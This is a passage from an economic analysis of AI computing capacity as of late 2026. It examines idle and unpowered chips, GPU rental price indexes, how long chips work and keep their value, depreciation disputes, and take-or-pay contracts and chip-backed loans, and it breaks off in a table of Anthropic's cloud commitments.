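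People who think ideas or researchers limit progress, as Sandberg suspected in 2010, expect less from extra chips. An appendix to the paper on time horizons partly accounts for this by making progress depend on both compute and research staff. It uses an estimate that staff account for about two-thirds of the combined effect at OpenAI and compute for one-third. Halving the growth of compute then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because larger training runs still help directly in that calculation, which they would not do in a pretraining stall.

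The two versions differ much more on the value of extra experiments. The next table applies them to the laboratory with a million chips. It shows how far ahead or behind the laboratory's algorithms would eventually be if its experiment compute changed permanently, using the paper's estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold per year.

| Permanent change in experiment compute | If only compute matters | If staff account for two-thirds |
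|---|---|---|
| Add the chips from final runs (+11%) | 1 month ahead | 10 days ahead |
| Add all the serving chips (+111%) | 7 months ahead | 2 months ahead |
| Give half the experiment chips to a successor | 6 months behind | 2 months behind |

Even if only compute matters, adding the chips from final runs would bring little extra progress. The numbers for individual changes are rough, partly because OpenAI's compute and staff have grown together, so it is hard to tell which caused the progress. Both versions also assume that a laboratory can always turn more compute into more progress, although its researchers have limited time to design experiments and interpret the results.

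How much extra chips speed up research also depends on whether experiments must run one after another. Suppose researchers have 100 ideas, and each takes 1,000 chips and 39 days to test. Testing them all would take over a year with 10,000 chips and 39 days with 100,000. More chips than that would help only if each test could run faster on a larger cluster. If it couldn't, and the researchers then needed four more rounds, each based on the results of the one before, the work would take at least 195 days however many chips they had.

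The same limits make it less disruptive to move experiment chips to a successor method once someone has found one. Barnett expects researchers who are short of compute to run smaller experiments and to stop unpromising ones earlier. A laboratory that moved half its experiment chips to the new method could begin by cancelling its least promising work, so its other research might be set back less than the table suggests.

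## Whether AI chips are idle now

A laboratory with enough spare chips could try a successor method without cancelling any experiments. In late 2026, cloud companies complain of a severe shortage of computing power, while journalists report that billions of dollars' worth of chips are sitting in warehouses. Both accounts can be right, because people use "utilization" to mean at least five different things.

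### Five kinds of unused capacity

Suppose companies have bought 100 chips, and 80 of them have power. Epoch AI's shorter estimate of the delay between sale and operation implies that share for the end of 2025. The other numbers are invented. Customers and internal teams have reserved 76 of the 80, and 57 of those are running a job at a given moment. If they run at an MFU of 30%, they do as much arithmetic as 17 chips would at peak speed. A cloud company could truthfully report a utilization of 95% (76 of 80) and a critic 17% (17 of 100), though only four chips have power and no user.

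The remaining measure compares the electricity a site draws with the amount in its contract. The table shows roughly how long it would take to start using each kind of unused capacity for a new method.

| What is unused | Who could release it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Chips without power | The owner, after connecting electricity and cooling | Months to years |
| Powered chips that nobody has rented | The cloud company | Hours to days |
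| Rented chips with no job to run | The customer | Minutes to days, but in small groups |
| Arithmetic capacity of busy chips | Engineers, by improving the software | Weeks to months, and no chips become free |
| Power that a site pays for but doesn't draw | The site's operator, by adding chips | Months |

A low MFU says little about spare chips, because a busy chip's memory may already be running at full speed.

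Unused power could be valuable when electricity is scarcer than chips. Rod Evans of Nvidia says that a company with a contract for 100 megawatts gets 93 "with a bit of luck", according to TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*. He estimates that 20% of the electricity a data center does use goes to cooling and power distribution, and another 10% to badly configured racks, failures and restarts. Nvidia and its partner Vertiv sell equipment meant to reduce these losses, so they have an interest in high estimates. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips can need 142 kilowatts, so every 10 megawatts a site recovered would power about 70 more racks, or 5,000 chips, once the operator had bought and installed them.

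### Rental prices in 2026

Several firms publish indexes of the hourly price of renting an Nvidia chip. The indexes all show a large rise in 2026, but at different times.

Ornn's index prices for the H100 and the newer B200 fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter and recovered in the spring, according to iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that Ornn's B200 price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. Silicon Data's B200 index was at its lowest in January and reached a record in March, according to Long (龙), in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*. iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU* (2026) gives Silicon Data's prices for early August. The latest prices come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name its index.

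| Time in 2026 | Index | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Silicon Data | just under $2 | – | $4.29 at the lowest |
| Early March | Ornn | – | $2.03 | $2.31 |
| March | Silicon Data | – | – | $6.11 at the highest |
| Mid-April | Ornn | – | $3.15 | $4.95 |
| Early August | Silicon Data | nearly $3 | – | $5.50–5.80 |
| October | Silicon Data | – | – | $6.01 |
| November 28 | not named | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 |

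The two H200 prices from Ornn are derived from the gap between B200 and H200 prices that Tunguz reports. In March, one firm's B200 price was more than twice the other's, probably because they covered different sellers and rental terms. Following one index over time is therefore safer than comparing prices from several. Some of the jump between October and November, for example, may come from the change of index.

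Even reports about a single index can conflict. In the autumn, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a post on how chip prices in Ornn's index had changed since January 1. According to iXBT's report on the post, the H200 had risen 143%, the B200 111% and the H100 54%. Asianet Newsable gives rises of 160%, 120% and 35% for the same chips, and says prices were 9–143% above the level that six-year depreciation would predict. The price rises in iXBT's list also range from 9% to 143%, so iXBT may have mistaken one measure for the other.

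The arithmetic supports this for the H100. About ten months into a six-year schedule, the predicted price would be roughly 13% below January's, so a chip whose price had risen 35% would be about 55% above the predicted price. But by the same calculation the H200 would be almost 200% above the schedule, so this doesn't explain the whole conflict. On either account, the H200's price more than doubled and the H100's rose by between a third and a half.

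The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. In late November it cost 2.3 times as much to rent, although the two chips count equally in H100-equivalents. Memory matters most for inference and for the rollouts in RL, so the price gap suggests that renters were especially short of chips for those uses. H200s may also just have been harder to find.

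### Advertised prices and completed rentals

In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals from specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 per hour. The median advertised price was $3.53, based on 36 listings from 34 providers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index gives more weight to large deals, and large customers can usually negotiate a discount. The advertised prices were for on-demand chips, which cost more because customers can give them up at any time. The median also includes expensive listings that nobody accepts. The $0.79 gap therefore doesn't measure how many chips were idle.

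Other indexes mix the two kinds of price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average that combines prices listed by large clouds, specialist clouds and marketplaces with contract prices from the firm's own surveys.

High prices are still good evidence that few powered chips lack a customer. The owner of an unrented chip gains by renting it out at any price above its running cost. Electricity for a GB300 costs about 20 cents an hour, assuming 142 kilowatts per rack and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If many powered chips were unrented, competing owners would probably cut their prices a long way toward that level. Prices of $3 an hour for an H100 and almost $10 an hour for a B200 are hard to reconcile with a large surplus on the rental market.

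H100 servers also seem to be scarce in China. In early September, a customer there offered up to 100,000 yuan a month for each eight-chip server on a three-month rental and found none. The highest going rate in the Yangtze River Delta had just reached 87,000 yuan, according to SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. US export controls make advanced chips harder to get in China than elsewhere, so this is better evidence of a local shortage than of a global one.

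Rental prices are much weaker evidence about chips that aren't on the market. A laboratory might leave some of its own chips unused. A customer who expects a shortage might also reserve more chips than it needs, which raises prices while leaving chips idle. This is more likely when cloud companies require long contracts. CoreWeave reportedly raised its prices by 20% in the spring and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, though the source is Feedbagel's *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*, a short summary of another article.

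### What companies say about demand

Anthropic was raising money when it told investors that demand exceeded its compute, so it had a reason to say so. Demand can also exceed supply because a product is cheap. The company's heavy spending on expensive short-term capacity is stronger evidence, because it would have had little reason to buy that capacity if many usable chips were idle.

Amazon made similar statements with its third-quarter results. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company had a clear view of demand for AI computing through 2029, according to Singh (2026) in *Explained*. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on capital equipment in 2026 and more in 2027. Its spending already exceeded the cash coming in, leaving free cash flow of −$42.4 billion over the previous twelve months. John Felton, finance chief of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had insisted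 earlier that "the demand is real" and pointed to almost $500 billion in outstanding orders, according to SMM's *AWS CFO*. Those orders include future purchases by AI laboratories, so they are better evidence of planned use than of current use.

Remarks from an internal AWS meeting are useful evidence because the speaker wasn't addressing investors. The executive in charge of AI infrastructure recalled that in 2023 the company had promised CEO Andy Jassy that its capacity shortage would end by 2027. Long reports that Amazon now expects demand to still exceed its capacity in 2027.

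The largest cloud companies have also been renting from smaller ones. In the six months to March 2026, BNEF, an energy research group, tracked such leases that could be worth more than $100 billion in total. In the spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Six months earlier, most observers had expected rents for older chips to fall steeply as newer ones arrived.

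### Chips without electricity

Amazon also has some of the best-documented idle chips. On October 21, Business Insider reported from internal e-mails that AWS expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August and $3 billion worth a month after that. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) describes finished racks waiting in warehouses because some of Amazon's data centers had room for more racks but not enough electricity. Amazon used to pay for racks when it installed them, but it now takes ownership earlier, apparently so that competitors don't get them first.

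The e-mails don't show how many of the racks are idle or for how long. Amazon told Business Insider that keeping hardware close to its future site is "best business practice", and IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* notes that some of the delivered hardware may already be in use.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that an AI campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. At about $27 billion of equipment per gigawatt, the August delivery would need roughly 180 megawatts and contain about 90,000 chips. As an upper limit, if Amazon installed nothing that arrived from August through December, it would have $17 billion of equipment in storage, enough for about 620 megawatts. Its data centers already run on 13,900 megawatts, though much of that is for ordinary cloud computing.

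Owners could switch off older servers and give their electricity to the stored racks. But GB300 racks need liquid cooling and far more power in a given space than most older equipment, and Van Nieuwerburgh notes that many existing data centers would need extensive rebuilding to hold them. New sites are also slow to build. Projects in west Texas take two or three years, and plumbers and electricians are so scarce there that Amazon has to build housing for construction workers.

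Delays like these may become more common. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects about half of the AI capacity scheduled between now and 2028 to open on time, compared with a historical average of 72% for data centers, as David Goldman (2026) of CNN reports in *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*. Morgan Stanley forecasts that US data centers will be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028. SemiAnalysis disputes widely repeated claims that half of the data centers due in 2026 are late. It argues that these estimates count every announcement as a real project, so many of the "delayed" sites never had a realistic schedule. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, but its objection is reasonable, and a project that has only been announced probably has no chips waiting for it.

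### Zitron's estimate for the whole industry

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and critic of the AI boom, estimated in September 2026 that chips worth $200–300 billion might be in storage or without power. If he is right, the idle stock is far larger than Amazon's e-mails suggest. At Van Nieuwerburgh's ratio, those chips would need 7–11 gigawatts of power.

Much of the evidence concerns Microsoft. *Where're All The AI Chips* (Zitron, 2026) cites a source who counted about 2.2 million GPUs at the company, worth around $50 billion and needing about 2 gigawatts of power. Bloomberg later reported that Microsoft had 12 gigawatts of data-center capacity, of which only about 2 were for AI chips. Microsoft had claimed to be adding a gigawatt every quarter. Zitron infers that data centers are opening much more slowly than people think and that most of the industry's new GPUs are in storage.

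That conclusion depends on how many chips Microsoft bought in total. Without that number, a small number of chips in operation could mean that the company had many in storage or that it had bought fewer than people assumed. The gigawatts Microsoft added could also have been for ordinary servers. When Zitron first received the data, he couldn't tell whether it included chips set aside for OpenAI. His estimate for the industry is four to six times the value of all the GPUs the source counted at Microsoft, so it depends heavily on what is happening at other companies.

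The total is less surprising when compared with the rate of spending. If companies buy equipment at a steady rate,

equipment awaiting use = purchases per month × months of delay.

Van Nieuwerburgh cites a projection that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together spend more than $800 billion on capital equipment in 2026. If two-thirds of that is for computing equipment, they will buy about $44 billion worth a month. Zitron's $200–300 billion would then correspond to a delay of 4.5–7 months, close to the six months in the longer of Epoch AI's two estimates. The comparison is rough because some of the spending isn't for AI and other companies buy chips too. But it suggests that even a stock as large as Zitron's could be mostly hardware on its way into service.

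Zitron also writes that buyers take years to install their GPUs. If the delay were two years, almost everything these five companies bought in 2025 and 2026 would still be in storage. At the same ratio, that would be about $800 billion, far more than his own estimate.

For a successor method, how long the stored chips take to be connected matters more than how much they are worth. If companies connect them gradually, they will add to the normal growth of the stock over the next year or two. They could contribute to a sudden increase in scale only if a lot of power became available at once or owners diverted electricity from other work.

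### Unused chips in ordinary companies

Companies outside the AI industry may waste much of the capacity they rent. Gilad Elyashar of ScaleOps said in an interview at an Amazon conference in December that customers often leave capacity unused even while the shortage prevents them from expanding (Stevens, *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages*, 2026). ScaleOps sells software that reassigns such capacity. Elyashar wasn't presenting a survey, and his remarks also covered ordinary processors and memory, so they can't be used to estimate what share of AI chips is idle.

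Some of this capacity is hard to use for anything else. Elyashar described a customer whose AI agents went from using no processors to 42 in less than a minute, then stopped. A company that reserves enough for such peaks will have idle hardware most of the time, but it can lend this out only for jobs it can interrupt. RL rollouts might qualify, but a large synchronized training run would not. To assemble 100,000 of these chips, a laboratory would also have to deal with many companies, each with a few to spare.

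### Which readings would change first in a stall

Conditions in late 2026 fit the absorption view best. Other customers would quickly take most of the powered chips that a laboratory gave up, and demand shows no sign yet of the collapse that the decay view predicts. The reserve view remains plausible only if it counts redeployable compute. A developer who wanted a very large number of chips within weeks would have to take them from other work, because most idle chips either lack electricity or are scattered among many customers.

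If this changed in a stall, short-term rental prices would probably be among the first things to fall, since they can move within days. Prices for future delivery might fall even earlier. In May, Ornn and the exchange operator ICE announced plans for futures contracts on GPU rentals, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. Traders could use these to bet on a fall in demand before any chips became idle.

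Prices would also help distinguish a pretraining stall from a general slump. If only pretraining lost its value, large clusters with very fast networks should become cheaper relative to single servers, while chips with plenty of memory should keep their price. In a general slump, all of these prices would fall. Over the following months, cloud companies might accept shorter contracts, and laboratories might try to sublet capacity they had reserved. Revenue and order backlogs would fall later, because customers would still owe payments under existing contracts.

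The number of chips in warehouses would be a poor early sign. Deliveries lag behind orders, so the number might rise at first. If the companies then cut new orders while data centers kept opening, the warehouses would empty just as powered chips began to sit idle.

A short fall in prices wouldn't be enough to identify a stall either. Ornn's B200 price was down by about a quarter in early 2026, but by the autumn it was more than double its January level. The H200 price rose sharply in late May, fell by about a quarter, and then started to climb again.

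## How long AI chips keep their value

A successor method that arrived late in a stall could use today's chips only if they still worked and someone had kept them. People who argue about how long chips last often mix up three lifetimes. A chip's physical life is how long it works. Its economic life is how long running it earns more than the electricity and space cost. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase price in its accounts.

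### How long the chips work

An unnamed AI architect at Google claimed that data-center GPUs last only one to three years under heavy use, according to BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces the claim to a single 2024 post and compares it with records from large clusters.

The best-known record of AI chip failures comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, faulty GPUs caused 148 unplanned stoppages and their memory caused another 72, or about nine stoppages a year for every hundred chips. Meta was counting interruptions to the job, and engineers can clear most memory errors with a restart, so the 9% failure rate people often cite from these figures overstates how many chips fail permanently.

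Staff at Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois, replaced chips at a rate of 0.36% a year for its 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) and 0.82% a year for its 608 H100s. These rates are based on only six replacements, apparently four A100s and two H100s. With two failures, the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. The H100 figures also cover just 146 days, too short to show what happens as the chips age. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 of the still older V100s for five and a half years at over 80% utilization. Only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct.

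Cloud companies have kept chips in use for longer than any of these records. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. Zeoli says chip failure wasn't the reason in either case. Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, said the company's own seven- and eight-year-old chips were still fully used, though that doesn't show how many of the original chips were left.

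iXBT reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that software updates had lengthened the actual lifespan of a GPU from about four years to eight or more. Nvidia benefits if buyers believe this, but the retirement dates support his claim. Software can also end a chip's life. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped support for the V100's generation from the new version of CUDA, its software for running calculations on its chips. Owners can stay on an older version, but programs written for a successor method might not run on that version.

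### When running a chip stops paying

Amazon's cloud business rented out the A100 for $4.10 an hour in 2020. By September 2026 the price had fallen to between $1.02 and $1.58, or by about 18% a year. Zeoli puts the cost of keeping one running at about $0.40 an hour, mostly for data center space, with $0.05 for electricity. A six-year-old A100 therefore still rented for about three times what it cost to run. If the rent kept falling at the same rate, it would reach $0.40 in about six more years.

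H100 rents could fall further than A100 rents before owners would do better to switch the chips off. Completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in October 2026, so if an H100 cost the same to run as an A100, its rent could drop by 85% before that point. The real margin is a little smaller because the H100 uses more electricity. Rents have already fallen almost that far once, from more than $8 in the summer of 2023 to $1.70 for a one-year contract in October 2025, when they were still about four times the running cost.

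A shortage of electricity can make the economic life shorter than this. Newer chips do more work per watt, so an operator short of power may replace a working chip with a better one (Feeley 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). This pressure would ease in a stall if companies bought fewer new chips.

Cheap electricity can also extend a chip's life. DSHR's Blog (2026) compares AI chips to cryptocurrency mining machines, which owners often install in shipping containers and move to places with cheaper power as the machines age. No one seems to have done this with Nvidia's racks yet, and it would be harder because the racks need much more carefully controlled conditions.

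### Accounting lives and Burry's charge

A company's management estimates the accounting life of its equipment. Amazon lengthened its estimate for servers from four years to five in 2022 and to six in 2024. According to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, these changes and a similar one for networking equipment reduced depreciation, the yearly charge for the equipment, by more than $3 billion in each of those years. In January 2025, Amazon went back to five years for some of its servers and networking equipment, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. This added $1.4 billion to that year's depreciation (Amazon, 2026).

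In the same month, Meta (2025) raised its estimate to 5.5 years, which it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* gives six years for most of its servers and network equipment. Microsoft moved from four years to six in 2022. CoreWeave also uses six years, according to Bizety's *GPU Depreciation*.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued in November 2025 that such estimates are far too long for chips that Nvidia replaces with a better model every 12 to 18 months. He calculated that large technology companies would understate their costs by up to $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, raising their reported profits by about 20%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* (2026).

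If a company spreads the cost of a $40,000 chip over six years, it records an expense of about $6,700 a year. If it uses three years, it records about $13,300 a year and then nothing. The total is the same, but the six-year schedule raises the company's reported profit in the first three years.

Nvidia answered in a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts. Dubach reports that the company pointed to A100s from 2020 that were still in heavy use. Webull quotes Burry's reply that this argument "confuses physical utilization with value creation". He said airlines keep old planes for the busiest holidays, but those planes earn little. His concern was newer chips, which he thought could become obsolete between 2026 and 2028, according to Tiger Brokers' *"Big Short" Investor Burry Responds to NVIDIA Memo, Confirms Holding Put Options*.

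Companies that own the chips agree with Nvidia. Stephen Balaban, co-founder of the chip-rental company Lambda, says in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* that people who expected owners to throw GPUs out after five years were "completely wrong". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs after writing off their full cost, because computing power remained scarce.

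The A100's rent is evidence of profit as well as use, though Burry is right that use alone doesn't prove profit. Whether the chips he is worried about are profitable depends on when the owner bought them. Zeoli follows an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, and was rented out 70% of the time. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in the first year and $17,800 in the second, so it paid for itself in less than a year and a half. If the rent had been $2.35 an hour from the start, the rate for one-year contracts in March 2026, the chip would have earned about $12,000 a year and taken 3.3 years to pay for itself. At that rent, the buyer would lose money if Burry's shorter lifetimes turned out to be correct.

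Most chips are also still in their best-earning years. If the number of installed chips grows 50% a year and each lasts six years, 61% of them are no more than two years old. Growth therefore keeps straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount each year, low relative to income. Zeoli calculates that depreciation equals 31% of the cash such a fleet earns. If the fleet stopped growing, the share would rise to 40% as the chips aged. In a stall, reported profits could fall even if no chip failed and rents fell no faster than usual.

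### Why old chips gained value in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Andreessen Horowitz compared chip rents with a six-year straight-line depreciation schedule and found that every chip's rent was above it. Even the A100, already six years old, cost more to rent than it had in January, according to Asianet Newsable. This surprised the market. SemiAnalysis notes that financial analysts had recently criticized any cloud company that assumed a six-year life for its chips.

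In an ordinary market, new chips limit what anyone will pay for old ones. Suppose a new chip does three times as much work as an old one and rents for $6 an hour. A customer who can get either will pay no more than about $2 for the old one. During a shortage, the new chips are fully booked, so customers who can't get them bid for old ones, and the price can rise above $2.

A stall could bring the limit back. If demand weakened until anyone could rent the new chip for $3, the old one would be worth at most $1. Nvidia now releases a new generation every year, so the limit would fall further as better chips reached the market. Huang joked in March 2025 that once the Blackwell generation was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away" (Hoppers are chips such as the H100). But a year and a half later, Zuckerberg said an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier.

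A stall confined to pretraining would probably free too few chips to end the shortage, so rents would fall sharply only if demand for inference and experiments also weakened. The high rents of 2026 are good evidence that old chips are still useful, but they don't reliably predict what those chips would earn in a slump.

### How much of the stock would survive

Suppose companies stopped buying AI chips altogether and a share *d* of the remaining stock retired each year. If the stock at the start is *N*(0), the stock after *T* years is

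*N*(*T*) = *N*(0) × (1 − *d*)^*T*.

If purchases continue at a lower rate, with *P* chips arriving at the end of each year, it is

*N*(*T*) = *N*(0) × (1 − *d*)^*T* + *P* × (1 − (1 − *d*)^*T*) / *d*.

The table applies both formulas to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. A *d* of 1% covers little more than hardware failures. A *d* of one in six corresponds to an average life of six years, and one in three to three years. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so companies added about 13.3 million that year. The last column assumes they keep buying chips, but only a quarter of that number each year.

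| Share retiring each year | After 2 years, no purchases | After 5 years, no purchases | After 5 years, with 3.3 million added a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.6 million (98%) | 19.0 million (95%) | 35.4 million |
| One in six | 13.9 million (69%) | 8.0 million (40%) | 20.0 million |
| One in three | 8.9 million (44%) | 2.6 million (13%) | 11.3 million |

If chips last six years on average, annual purchases a quarter the size of those in 2025 would keep the stock the same size indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, the computing power a dollar buys has historically risen about 30% a year. At that rate, the same number of H100-equivalents would cost about a quarter as much after five years. The stock would therefore shrink only if companies cut their purchases very deeply or retired chips much faster than they do now.

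The formula treats old and new chips as equally likely to retire, which is reasonable for random failures but not for ageing. Two-thirds of the 20 million chips were less than a year old at the end of 2025. If every chip lasted exactly six years and purchases stopped, about 99% would remain after two years and 67% after five, and nearly all the rest would retire during the sixth year. Most of the stock would therefore still be available for a successor that arrived in 2030, but almost none would be left by 2032.

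### Better algorithms on old chips

While the stock shrinks, better algorithms may let each remaining chip do more. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor *g* each year, then after *T* years the stock can do as much as *N*(*T*) × *g*^*T* chips could at the start. This number grows as long as *g* is greater than 1 / (1 − *d*). If the stock loses a third of its chips each year, a 1.5-fold yearly gain offsets the loss.

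Estimates of *g* vary widely. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use about 3.5. Patel and Han's results for small models imply about 1.88. They found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model recipes, which multiply to about 44 over six years. Better recipes alone gave only about a 1.24-fold gain a year. The next table shows how much work the stock could do after five years without purchases, compared with the start.

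| Yearly gain from algorithms | One in six chips retires each year | One in three retires each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 (recipes only) | 1.2 times | 0.4 times |
| 1.88 (recipes and data) | 9 times | 3 times |
| 3.5 | 210 times | 70 times |

The high figures are probably too optimistic for a stall. Developers made these gains while their budgets for experiments were growing quickly, and progress might slow if that growth slowed. The gains are also mostly in training language models. In a pretraining stall, a company could use them to reproduce an existing model with less compute, but by assumption it would get too little from a larger run to justify one. More efficient inference would still be useful, because the same chips could serve more customers.

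Only some of the gains would carry over to a different method. Better text datasets would help a successor that learned from text, but not one that learned mainly from its own experience. Techniques for spreading a training run over many chips would help almost any large neural network, whereas improvements to the transformer would help only methods that used a similar architecture. A completely new method might start with none of these gains, but researchers might improve it quickly because they would have only just started working on it. For such a method, the number of surviving chips is a better guide than the larger figures in the table.

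Better algorithms can raise or lower the market value of old chips. In a shortage, customers might pay more for a chip that can do more. But if demand is limited, they need fewer chips for the same work, and rental prices fall.

### Lost value and lost computing ability

Writing an H100 down to zero after six years doesn't change what calculations it can do. At the replacement rate from Delta, about 95% of a group of H100s would still work after six years. A hundred thousand working H100s at 30% utilization could repeat a training run the size of GPT-4's in eight days.

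Low market value could even help developers of a successor method, who would pay less for chips and compete with fewer customers for them. The decay view is therefore right about the stock of chips only if falling value also leads owners to discard them or stop maintaining them.

That could happen if rents stayed below running costs for years. At Zeoli's rates for the A100, 100,000 chips cost about $44 million a year in electricity and $315 million in data-center space, so switching them off would not save much unless the owner could also give up the space. An owner already committed to paying for the space would run the chips for almost any rent above the price of electricity. Owners who could give up the space would have a strong reason to sell the chips or store them. Stored chips might still work when a successor arrived, but like Amazon's racks in 2026, they would need a building with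 power and cooling before anyone could use them.

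## Compute contracts and chip-backed debt

AI developers sign contracts for computing capacity years before they know how much they will need, and many cloud companies borrow against those contracts to buy chips. Early in a pretraining stall, the contracts would help keep the chips in use, because the developers would owe the money anyway. If the stall cut revenue for long enough, some developers would stop paying, and lenders could end up owning the chips.

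### Why take-or-pay keeps chips busy

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer must pay for an agreed amount of capacity, whether or not it uses all of it. Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. It can leave the contract only if Amazon commits a material breach, a serious failure to keep its side of the deal.

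The minimum averages about $11 billion a year. Suppose that one year Anthropic has only $8 billion worth of work that justifies the normal price. It pays $11 billion anyway, so using the other $3 billion worth of computing costs it almost nothing extra. An experiment that needs $2 million worth of computing and has an expected benefit of $1 million normally isn't worth running, but it becomes worthwhile if the computing is already paid for and the only new cost is $50,000 of staff time. Anthropic could also use the spare computing to offer customers lower prices or let its models reason for longer.

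A developer pays full price for each chip-hour above the contract minimum, so one that needed less computing would probably cut its use to about the minimum and find low-value uses for any committed hours it didn't need. If it leases the chips and pays for the electricity itself, each extra hour of use costs a little more than under such a contract, but 20 cents an hour for a GB300 is small compared with a rent of several dollars.

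A developer that has already paid for computing can gain from selling its models' output even at very low prices, so competitors might have to cut their prices too. Take-or-pay contracts could therefore keep chips running while making it harder for anyone to earn enough from the chips to repay a loan.

These contracts cover less of the capacity in use today than the headline totals suggest. About half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was for short-term capacity. Because this capacity cost more per chip, it probably made up less than half of Anthropic's chips, but the company could still have given up a large part of its computing fairly quickly.

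### From the laboratory to the lender

A neocloud is a specialist company that rents out AI chips, often bought with debt. Suppose one buys an H100 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and borrows $32,000 of that at 10% interest over four years. A laboratory agrees to pay $2.35 an hour for the chip on a take-or-pay basis, which comes to $20,600 a year. If running the chip costs $0.40 an hour, the estimate for an A100, each dollar from the laboratory divides like this:

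| Where the dollar goes | Amount per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, space and other running costs | $3,500 | 17 cents |
| Interest and repayments to the lender | $10,100 | 49 cents |
| Left for the neocloud | $7,000 | 34 cents |

The neocloud has to recover its own $8,000 and pay for its offices and sales staff out of the last 34 cents. It can keep up its loan payments as long as the rent stays above $1.55 an hour. One-year contracts for H100s fell to $1.70 in October 2025, so a neocloud that had to renew its contracts at that price would have had a margin of only 15 cents an hour.

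The lender is protected by a claim on the laboratory's payments and by the right to seize the chip if the neocloud defaults. The contract matters more at first, because the chip loses value while the loan is outstanding. A loan based on a four-year contract with a reliable customer is much safer than one that depends on finding new customers every few months.

CoreWeave was an early user of such loans. In 2023 it arranged to borrow up to $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone, at an interest rate more than nine percentage points above a benchmark. In 2025 it arranged a $2.6 billion loan to serve a contract with OpenAI, at four points above the benchmark. These are delayed-draw loans, so the borrower takes the money in stages as it pays for equipment. If a customer cancelled before the chips arrived, the borrower might never draw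 the full amount.

Some newer deals leave out the neocloud. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), a summary of reporting by Fortune, describes a $63 billion arrangement from October 2026. Three banks and Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from the chip designer Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment has to be sold for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will cover the shortfall up to that level.

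Suppose $40 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $10 billion. The guaranteed level is $29 billion, so Broadcom pays $19 billion and the financiers lose $11 billion. If the equipment sells for more than $29 billion, Broadcom pays nothing. Its maximum liability is about $43 billion.

Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes an earlier deal of the same type that Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June. No one had publicly confirmed at the time that it had closed. The deal had about $31 billion of senior notes, which Broadcom would support, and $4.5 billion of junior notes, whose holders would normally take the first losses.

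The guarantees make it easier to borrow, but Broadcom would have to pay when a slump was also reducing its chip sales. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, the Columbia professor who estimated the cost of AI campuses, told Fortune that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's IPO filings give the most detailed public account of any AI laboratory's obligations. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments to the company's three largest cloud suppliers, as disclosed in the November 2 amendment.

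| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
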